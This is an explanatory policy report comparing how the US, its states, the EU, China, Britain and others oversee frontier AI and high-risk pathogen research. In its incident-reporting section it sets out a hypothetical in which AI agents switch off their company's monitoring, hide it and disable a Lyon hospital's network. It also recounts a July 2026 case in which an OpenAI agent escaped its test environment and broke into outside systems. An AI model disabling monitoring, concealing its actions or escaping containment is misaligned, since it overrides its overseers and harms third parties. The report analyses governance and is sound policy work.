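# Who oversees frontier AI and high-risk biology: national rules, incentives to continue, and proposals for an international authority

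## What the research is, who does it and what oversight means

A small share of the work in frontier AI and high-risk biology could do serious harm far from where it takes place. Governments regulate both fields, mostly through national rules, and no international body can license, inspect or halt a project in either. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no system for verifying compliance, and no treaty is dedicated to frontier AI research.

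### What the terms cover

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the research that produces them. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people typically use for harmless tasks such as summarizing a lease. A model at the frontier three years ago is ordinary now, so a rule that names particular models soon becomes outdated. Some lawmakers have instead used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, but measures of scale are rough guides to capability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a small model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that achieves results comparable to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers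 inside a model.

Dual-use research is research with legitimate aims whose results could also cause serious harm. Gene editing is the standard example. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, list a cure for sickle cell disease among its uses, and warn that the same family of tools could in theory make viruses more transmissible and more lethal. In a loose sense almost all of biology is dual-use, so regulators work with a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern". According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, the American test is whether one can reasonably anticipate that the work will yield something that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. The answer depends heavily on how one interprets "reasonably" and "directly", and the scientist who proposes the experiment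 is usually the first to do so.

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. For example, scientists put the human insulin gene into bacteria so that the bacteria make insulin for diabetics. The American Society for Microbiology estimates that less than 1 percent of gain-of-function experiments relate to infectious disease and need a higher level of review. The society represents the people who do this research, so its estimate is not neutral, but critics are also worried about only a small part of the field.

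The boundary of that small part is less settled. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) counts as high-risk any research that adds, removes or enhances a trait in a microorganism in a way that could increase human illness or death. GAO chose this broad wording in January 2026 because federal definitions had kept changing. Six months later, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) changed them again. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment, and adds the condition that the work could have significant negative consequences for society.

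Biosafety means protecting people and the environment from accidents with biological agents, while biosecurity means protecting against theft and deliberate misuse of those agents. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4. BSL-3 is for agents that may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal disease. BSL-4, or maximum containment, is for agents that pose a high risk of airborne spread and may cause life-threatening disease that has no vaccine or treatment.

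### The four tasks of oversight

Oversight requires someone to make rules, know who is doing the work and where, check that they follow the rules, and penalize violations. Checking whether states keep an agreement is called verification. A governance gap is a risky activity that no rule covers, or one that a rule covers but nobody checks or enforces.

The American regulations on "select agents" cover all four tasks. The government lists dangerous agents and toxins, such as the Ebola and smallpox viruses, and sets requirements for their use and transfer. Two federal departments collect reports, inspect laboratories and monitor inventories, and violators face legal penalties.

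The July 2026 policy pursues the same tasks through conditions on federal funding. It bars federal funds for dangerous gain-of-function research. Researchers who apply for federal funds must state in writing whether their project meets the definition, which gives the government a record of who plans what. A review body may then randomly audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which researchers said their work did not meet the definition. Scientists and institutions that fail to recognise and report such research can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

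This system applies mainly to institutions that take federal funds, which must also report relevant work that others pay for. Other institutions are strongly encouraged, but not required, to set up equivalent procedures. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping the research at every American institution would need further legislation, and it "encourages" an end to such research in the rest of the world. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of human-pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. Some of those companies presumably hold federal grants, so the share of research that falls outside the policy is probably less than a quarter.

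Written rules are the easiest part of oversight to compare across countries, and most comparisons cover only those. GAO compared the published documents of ten other members of the G20, the group of large economies, with ten components of American laboratory practice. Nine of the ten had something comparable to at least one component. GAO did not examine whether any of them enforces its written rules.

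### Who can bind whom

Within a country, a legislature makes laws and courts apply them to everyone, whether or not they consent. No legislature or court has equivalent power over states. A treaty binds the states that join it, normally by signing and then ratifying it under their own procedures. A government can decline to join, and many treaties let members leave.

In limited cases, international law can bind a state without its specific consent. Customary law can bind a state that never signed a treaty, though a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can escape it. The UN Security Council can also impose obligations on every UN member, but members accepted that power when they joined the UN Charter, and each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a decision. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are, both hold a veto.

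A treaty seldom binds a company or laboratory directly. It obliges a government, which then has to pass and apply national law. National law carries penalties but mostly applies only within the country. A government can influence work elsewhere indirectly, for example by setting conditions on grants it makes abroad or on products sold in its own market.

Soft law means declarations, codes and voluntary commitments that carry no legal penalty. Governments and professions can agree on it quickly, but compliance depends on goodwill unless a binding rule or condition requires it. Soft law sometimes gains that kind of backing. The main American biosafety manual, for instance, is advisory, but some federal agencies make following it a condition of certain grants, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

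In this report, a central authority means an international body with legal power to set rules for states and to verify or enforce compliance. Neither frontier AI nor high-risk biology has one. Patrick and Barton describe the international arrangements for biology as a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with none above the others.

### Where frontier AI comes from

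The best public count of leading models comes from Epoch AI, a research group whose data Stanford HAI uses. Epoch's staff select "notable" models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation. For 2025 they list 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so some models count for more than one country.

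Companies alone produced 87 of the year's 95 notable models, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. A model can make the list for its citations, so "notable" is broader than "frontier", and fewer developers are at the frontier than these numbers suggest. That group includes Chinese as well as American developers. In March 2026 the top American model led the top Chinese one by 2.7 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

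The equipment used to train these models is also concentrated. Developers use large data centres of specialised chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, although that total is a poor guide to how many sites could train a frontier model.

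Outsiders can identify the developers but can see little of their work. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without the training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest systems.

### Where the high-containment laboratories are

Nobody has a reliable list of high-containment biology laboratories. The most recent figures come from a survey by Muluneh and colleagues, cited in a review by Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. The survey found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, with nearly half of the BSL-3 laboratories in the United States.

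Other counts are much lower. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) identified 69 BSL-4 laboratories in 27 countries, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. The World Health Organization reported 43 laboratories. In February 2026, GAO listed BSL-4 laboratories in 19 countries and Taiwan, with four more countries planning or building them. The counts differ partly because some include planned sites, and perhaps also because maximum containment has no single definition. Counts of countries with BSL-3 laboratories differ even more. *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness* cites a 2022 search of scientific publications that found them in 57 countries, while Muluneh gives 149. Sources have disagreed even about the United States, which is well documented. For 2008, Garbuglia and colleagues found one source that listed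 12 BSL-4 laboratories there, including some unconfirmed or unfinished, and another that listed five. No comprehensive international registry exists to resolve these differences.

King's College London had floor-space data for 46 of the BSL-4 sites, and 22 of those were smaller than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a singles tennis court. Of the 66 sites with known owners, 41 were government public-health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten belonged to universities and two were private. About three-quarters of the sites with known locations were in cities.

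Some of the riskiest work happens below BSL-4. Some gain-of-function experiments on potential pandemic pathogens have taken place in "BSL-3+" laboratories, which add precautions to the ordinary BSL-3 set. The same researchers found 57 of these laboratories, but no international guidance on what "BSL-3+" should mean.

Few of the host countries have rules on dual-use research. In the 2023 report, only one of the 27 countries with existing or planned BSL-4 laboratories had comprehensive dual-use legislation. Medical Brief, a South African news service, reports that this is Canada, whose law also covers experiments without government funding. George Mason University's *Continuing to Track the Labs that Handle the Most Dangerous Pathogens* (2022) used a looser test and found that three of 26 countries had any national policy on dual-use research. Muluneh's survey covered the much larger group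 of countries with at least one BSL-3 laboratory and found that 91.6 percent lacked guidelines for dual-use research of concern, which leaves about a dozen countries that have them.

### Why the harm can cross borders

An infected person can board a plane before feeling ill. Garbuglia and colleagues list six documented escapes of the SARS virus from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, all of which health authorities contained. They also cite a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which eight were fatal and 69 percent resulted from procedural errors by staff. The true number is probably higher, because reporting is not mandatory everywhere.

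The largest recent case began in 2019, when a factory in Lanzhou, China, that made *Brucella* vaccine for animals used expired disinfectant. The bacteria drifted into the surrounding area, including a nearby veterinary research institute. By the end of November 2020 the local health commission had reported 10,528 cases. The outbreak stayed local because *Brucella* rarely passes from person to person, but an agent that spreads easily between people might have travelled further.

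AI models cross borders as online services or downloadable files. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API, which lets customers' software use a model over the internet. The next most common form of release was unrestricted open weights, which anyone may download, alter and pass on. The developer cannot recall the copies. A release by a company in California or Hangzhou therefore affects people whose governments had no say in it. Economists use the term externality for harm that falls on people other than those who decide to run the risk.

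The evidence for the worst outcomes differs between the fields. Biologists can count past escapes, but there is no comparable record of catastrophic harm from AI, so the case for that risk rests on how the technology spreads and on expert judgement. When the United Nations (2026) released the first report of its 40-member scientific panel on AI, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users. His statement did not include a probability of such harm.

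### A short list and a long one

Frontier AI has few main developers, their chips come largely from one manufacturer, and their data centres are hard to hide. Identifying who does the work is therefore easier than checking it, since the important parts happen inside companies that disclose little. An agreement between two governments would cover most of the work, but they are rivals, either could refuse, and no outside body has the means to compel them. The concentration also applies much less to using models than to making them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an overseer has many more people to watch.

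An overseer of biology starts with thousands of laboratories. Most do work that nobody objects to, and a dangerous experiment can take place in the same room as a routine one, with the same equipment. Inspectors cannot use satellite pictures or electricity bills to tell the two apart, so they need records from inside the laboratory and depend heavily on what scientists declare about their own projects. Public ownership helps somewhat, because governments run most of the BSL-4 laboratories and could impose conditions on them without a new law. But regulatory arbitrage, the movement of work, money or products to the place with the loosest rules, is easier in biology than in AI. A biologist may need only a suitable laboratory, and by the highest count 149 countries have one, whereas training a frontier model takes a great many scarce chips and the power to run them.

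## How national rules for frontier AI differ

The few governments that could cover most frontier AI work have rules that differ in type and strictness. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but California makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York will do much the same from January 2027. Illinois will require incident reports from the same date and safety plans from January 2028. The European Union regulates models on its market, China regulates services for its public, and Britain relies on voluntary testing. None of these governments requires a developer to get permission before training a model.

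### Three American states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

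A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, guards unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The state sets no tests or safety limits of its own, but a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

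"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

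The major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, as the Legislature noted in the bill, so SB 53 mainly stops them from giving up the practice. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "a very light-touch approach". Lawmakers had cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced its text with one that follows SB 53, often word for word. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two statutes by the law firm Morrison Foerster. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. It also created a dedicated office, funded by developers,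 that can write further rules. A large developer must file a statement of its owners and contacts with that office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Unlike California, New York did not include protections for whistleblowers.

Illinois has copied most of this and added an audit requirement. From January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first American state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the auditor examines whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. The company may also redact the report before the public or the state sees it.

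None of the three laws provides for state inspectors. Officials review what companies send them, and an attorney general can sue if something is missing or false, so a violation that nobody reports may never come to light. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses cover only large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could ignore a reporting deadline without facing those penalties.

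### Washington's requests and three bills

The US federal government mainly makes requests of frontier AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to give officials up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The order does not give officials authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

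The White House issued a second executive order in September, together with an industry accord. At the announcement, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). In December, the administration and the companies set the accord's first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

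Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three leading proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

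Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

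Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies already find it hard to release a model over the White House's objection, regardless of the June order's terms. This control depends on the bargaining power of whoever holds office, and the next administration could drop it without a vote.

For a year the main argument in Washington was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. An executive order in December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court (*AI Policy Newsletter*, 2025). In June 2026 a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for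 Secure AI, a safety group, objected that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", in a report carried by ArcaMax. The sponsors narrowed their plan in July. The first FRONTIER Act would have preempted only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill.

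None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a weak federal statute that preempted state laws could leave less oversight than there is today.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer trained them. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, whereas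 California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the state's definition.

The EU AI Act's duties on models began on 2 August 2025. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. It did not give frontier developers more time, although some coverage treated it as a general retreat. The Commission's AI Office gained its full powers of investigation and enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The original Act gives models that were already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

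The AI Office's powers go well beyond anything in the American states. According to AI Tech Connect's summary, the office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require changes. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also made the office the sole overseer of AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This means 27 national regulators can no longer reach different conclusions about a product like ChatGPT. The enforcement powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell how firmly the office will use them.

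Much of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

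### China, Britain and South Korea

China regulates AI services when they are released to the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice this works like a licence, since a consumer service cannot launch until both steps are complete. A national standard lists 31 risks to test for, most of which concern banned political content, discrimination or infringement of people's rights. Since September 2025, services must also attach visible labels and hidden markers to AI-generated content. Regulators can order a company to correct or suspend a service.

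The 2023 measures exempt research and development that does not serve the mainland public, so they do not cover a powerful model kept inside a company. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in September 2024 by a national standards committee, comes closer to covering such models. It recommended registration for systems whose computing and reasoning abilities pass a certain threshold, with safety protections throughout their life cycle. This outlines a separate tier for advanced systems, but the document gave no number for the threshold and carries no penalty.

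Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical staff of any government, and developers give it access to models, often before release, under voluntary agreements. The institute can publish its findings or warn a company privately, but it cannot demand access to a model, delay a launch or impose a fine. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, but no bill has followed. The government is now promoting an international text, the Manchester Compact.

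South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 operations as a test for its safety duties, which include managing risks throughout a model's life. However, the maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### One model under all the rules

Suppose a Californian company with $20 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in February 2027. The training run uses 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the American states' threshold and 30 times the EU's. Some of the company's engineers work in New York, but none work in Illinois. In June, its staff start using the model for their own coding and research. In September, the company releases the model in the United States, Europe, Britain and South Korea, but not in China. In November, agents running on the model switch off the company's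 monitoring and hide that they did so. They also disable the network of a hospital in Lyon, and a patient dies.

| Government | Training | Internal use | Release | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Published framework; no notice of the run | Confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | Transparency report with risk summaries | Report within 15 days |
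| New York | Published framework and owner statement | As in California | Transparency report with risk summaries | Report within 72 hours |
| Illinois | Nothing, as the work is elsewhere | As in California | Owner statement and transparency report; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Report within 72 hours |
| US federal | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary review of up to 30 days | Nothing under AI law |
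| European Union | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 | Very little before release | Documentation, training-data summary, risk evaluation | Report "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| China | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless it serves the mainland public | Nothing, unless it serves the mainland public |
| Britain | Nothing | Nothing | Voluntary testing | Nothing under AI law |

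From February to September, the model exists but the public has no right to know about it. The Commission knows it is coming because the company plans to sell it in Europe. California, New York and Illinois receive summaries of whatever assessments the company chooses to make. California lets the company set its own reasonable timetable, while New York and Illinois must agree to any change. Nobody outside the company has to test the model during those months. If the company decides never to release it, the European duties largely cease to apply and only the state summaries remain.

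The company faces the most paperwork at release, but this causes very little delay. It can publish its American reports on the day of the launch, and no agency has to read them first. China is the exception, but its filing rule doesn't apply to a company that stays out of the Chinese market. South Korea would expect the company to manage the model's risks throughout, although its fines would be too small to have much influence on a firm of this size.

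The penalties differ far more than the duties. If the company fails to report the death in Lyon, California can seek up to $1 million, less than half an hour of the company's revenue, while the EU could fine it up to $600 million. The states' penalties apply to each violation, but it would take hundreds of violations to reach the EU maximum.

### How long a company may wait

If people are still in imminent danger after the attack, all three states require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. The states' other deadlines are 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. The EU code allows two days if the attack has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property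 or the environment.

These periods start at different times. California's starts when the company "discovers" a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, which could be days earlier, before engineers agree on the cause. Under the EU code, it starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A sensible company would probably prepare one report for the shortest deadline and send it to all the authorities, so California's longer period may make little difference to a company that also operates in New York.

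Britain has no deadline for reporting AI incidents. If the attack exposed the personal data of people in Britain, data protection law would give the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the regulator, but that duty covers the data breach, not the AI incident itself, and might fall on a different organisation. China's cybersecurity rules set deadlines of a few hours for reporting serious incidents on networks in the country.

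The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. In the three states, stolen weights or a loss of control count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

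A case from July 2026 shows how much this leaves out. During an evaluation, an OpenAI agent that used an unreleased internal prototype escaped its test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI software platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the incident under the wording of SB 53, the only state law then in force. If the patient in the example had survived unharmed, the company could also have argued that it had no duty to report, though the agents' concealment would have weakened that argument.

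### Whether the variety is useful

The case for letting governments differ is that nobody yet knows which rules work. A single national statute in 2025 would probably have looked like SB 53, and might have barred Illinois from trying independent audits. Five months after Illinois enacted its audit requirement, six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors. The timing does not prove that the law led to the promise, but Illinois had by then shown that requiring audits was politically possible. Illinois also adopted a 72-hour deadline that New York had tried first.

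The three states' frontier AI laws share the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, so the usual objection that companies cannot cope with a patchwork of conflicting rules looks weak. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies on compliance, concludes that the three laws together amount to a de facto national standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state regulation.

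But this similarity also weakens the argument that states can usefully experiment with different rules. Three nearly identical laws can test a deadline or an audit requirement, but not whether licensing, government testing or a lower compute threshold would work better, because none of the three laws includes them. The results will also be hard to interpret because incident reports are confidential and the states will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. At the present pace of development, lessons that arrive in 2029 will concern models several generations old.

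Critics also reply that all the experiments leave the same two areas largely uncovered. The gap in internal use is easier to fix, because the companies are subject to American law, they already write the assessments, and the SAFE AI Act would have officials test models before staff use them. The obstacle is political, since companies have strong reasons to keep unreleased models secret, and some of those reasons, such as the danger of theft, are good.

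State laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies in California, and Morrison Foerster suggests that it may apply beyond the state. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates in the state, which could include one that a New Yorker has downloaded from a Chinese company's website. But an attorney general would have little chance of collecting a $1 million judgment from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the United States. If a developer does not publish how much computation it used for training, officials must also estimate whether the model meets the compute threshold. The EU has more leverage because it can require a foreign provider to appoint a representative in Europe and can order a model off its market, though such an order would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

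## How national rules for high-risk biological research differ

Of the governments compared here, the United States has the most explicit ban on dangerous pathogen experiments, but the ban covers only federally funded work. China, Canada, Britain and the EU's member states regulate laboratories regardless of who funds them, but their officials mostly check that a laboratory can contain an agent and seldom decide whether an experiment should happen.

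### From a pause to a ban

American policy on gain-of-function research has changed under every president since 2014. That year the Obama administration paused funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The first Trump administration let funding resume in 2017 but required a panel in the federal health department to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments first. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), critics have long complained that these policies did not restrain the most dangerous work.

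Two other policies, from 2012 and 2014, covered dual-use research and relied on a list of 15 agents and toxins. In May 2024 the Biden administration merged all of these rules into one policy. The pandemic and concern about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan prompted the rewrite, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a story from the journal *Science* carried by the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

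Universities spent a year preparing for the merged policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, refused new applications for dangerous gain-of-function work and suspended projects it was already funding. Forty of those projects remain on hold under the new policy, about half on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of another *Science* story.

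### The July 2026 policy

The older dual-use rules let a scientist check an agent against a list. The new policy requires the scientist to judge what might result from an experiment with any agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. The U.S. Government sorts the riskiest work into two categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and "international research of concern".

Within the first category, work that seeks or achieves one of the seven listed outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, cannot receive federal money if it could seriously harm society. Work that "could potentially" lead to such an outcome is classed as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may fund it after a review. An outcome counts as potential when experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible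 but highly unlikely. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so reviewers could disagree about whether the same study is banned.

International research of concern is work done outside the United States. The US government cannot fund life sciences research, however harmless, in a "country of concern" such as China, or by foreign people and institutions on a list that it must publish. In other countries, a federal agency may fund work that could pose a threat only after assessing the danger and whether the foreign institution can oversee the work.

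In the United States, the lead scientist and an official appointed by the university must both certify each application, and the university must attest that the scientist classified the work correctly. If the study might be dangerous, a university committee of at least five experts works with the scientist to assess the risks and benefits and draw up a plan to reduce the risks. The plan must ensure that no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, so better containment alone is not enough, and in most cases the scientist has to change the experiment itself.

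The file then goes to a new government-wide review body, with members from fields including microbiology and law enforcement. Huxiu reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has argued that funding agencies will no longer evaluate their own work. The body is meant to respond within 90 days, or 30 for urgent national security cases.

Its independence is limited. The funding agencies set it up, and government officials can sit on it, although members must have no conflicts of interest. It only makes recommendations, so the agency that wants to fund a study still makes the final decision.

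A federally funded laboratory that finds it may be doing dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and tell its funder within 24 hours. The penalties can go beyond lost grants. Every award must say that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Under that law, a university that knowingly made a false attestation could owe three times the government's losses, and a whistleblower could bring the case.

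The start date is less clear than the penalties. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, and the White House approved the text on 20 July but released it on 28 July. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service, expected the policy to take effect in mid-November (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for NIH's guidance (*Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers). The suspended projects must wait for both that guidance and the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

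### Work that federal money does not reach

The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research prohibits only federal funding, and the research itself remains legal. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, nevertheless called the policy the first "explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research".

The U.S. government requires federally funded universities to report privately funded high-risk biological research once a year but does not require them to stop it. A university could therefore use a foundation's money for a study that it could not run with NIH money.

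When Boston University was questioned about a pathogen study in 2022, its officials said the federal review rules did not apply because the study had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to report a study that met the definition, but it could still go ahead.

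A company without federal money does not even have to report. The government warns that a lack of equivalent safeguards may count against a company that later seeks federal grants or contracts, but this matters only to companies that want such funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains that the select-agent programme is the only federal biosafety law with penalties that applies to companies without federal money, and that it covers only listed agents and toxins.

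NIH's ordinary biosafety rules are a condition of its awards, so they also apply only to institutions with NIH support. They currently cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft described by NIH (2026) would extend them to unmodified agents that cause human disease and require institutions to report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, but it would still not cover institutions without NIH support.

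The United States relies on grants mostly for constitutional reasons. A president can attach conditions to federal money without a new law, but only Congress can ban private research. Executive Order 14292 directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research that receives no federal funds. Fourteen months later, a footnote in the policy assigned that task to a working group. In Congress, three bills that the Congressional Research Service lists as options would also cover only federally funded research.

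### Laws that cover every laboratory

Elsewhere, governments rely more on statutes, which apply to both companies and universities. Governments still use guidance, mostly to address misuse.

| Government | Legal form | What brings work under the rules | Laboratories covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Funding conditions; statute for select agents | Judgement of likely outcomes; list of select agents | Those with federal money; all that hold select agents |
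| China | Statute and regulations | List of pathogens; risk class of the project | All |
| European Union | Directives that member states turn into law | Assessment of risk, with agents in four groups | All |
| Germany | Statute for safety; guidance for misuse | As in the EU; scientists' own judgement of misuse | All for safety; participating institutions for misuse |
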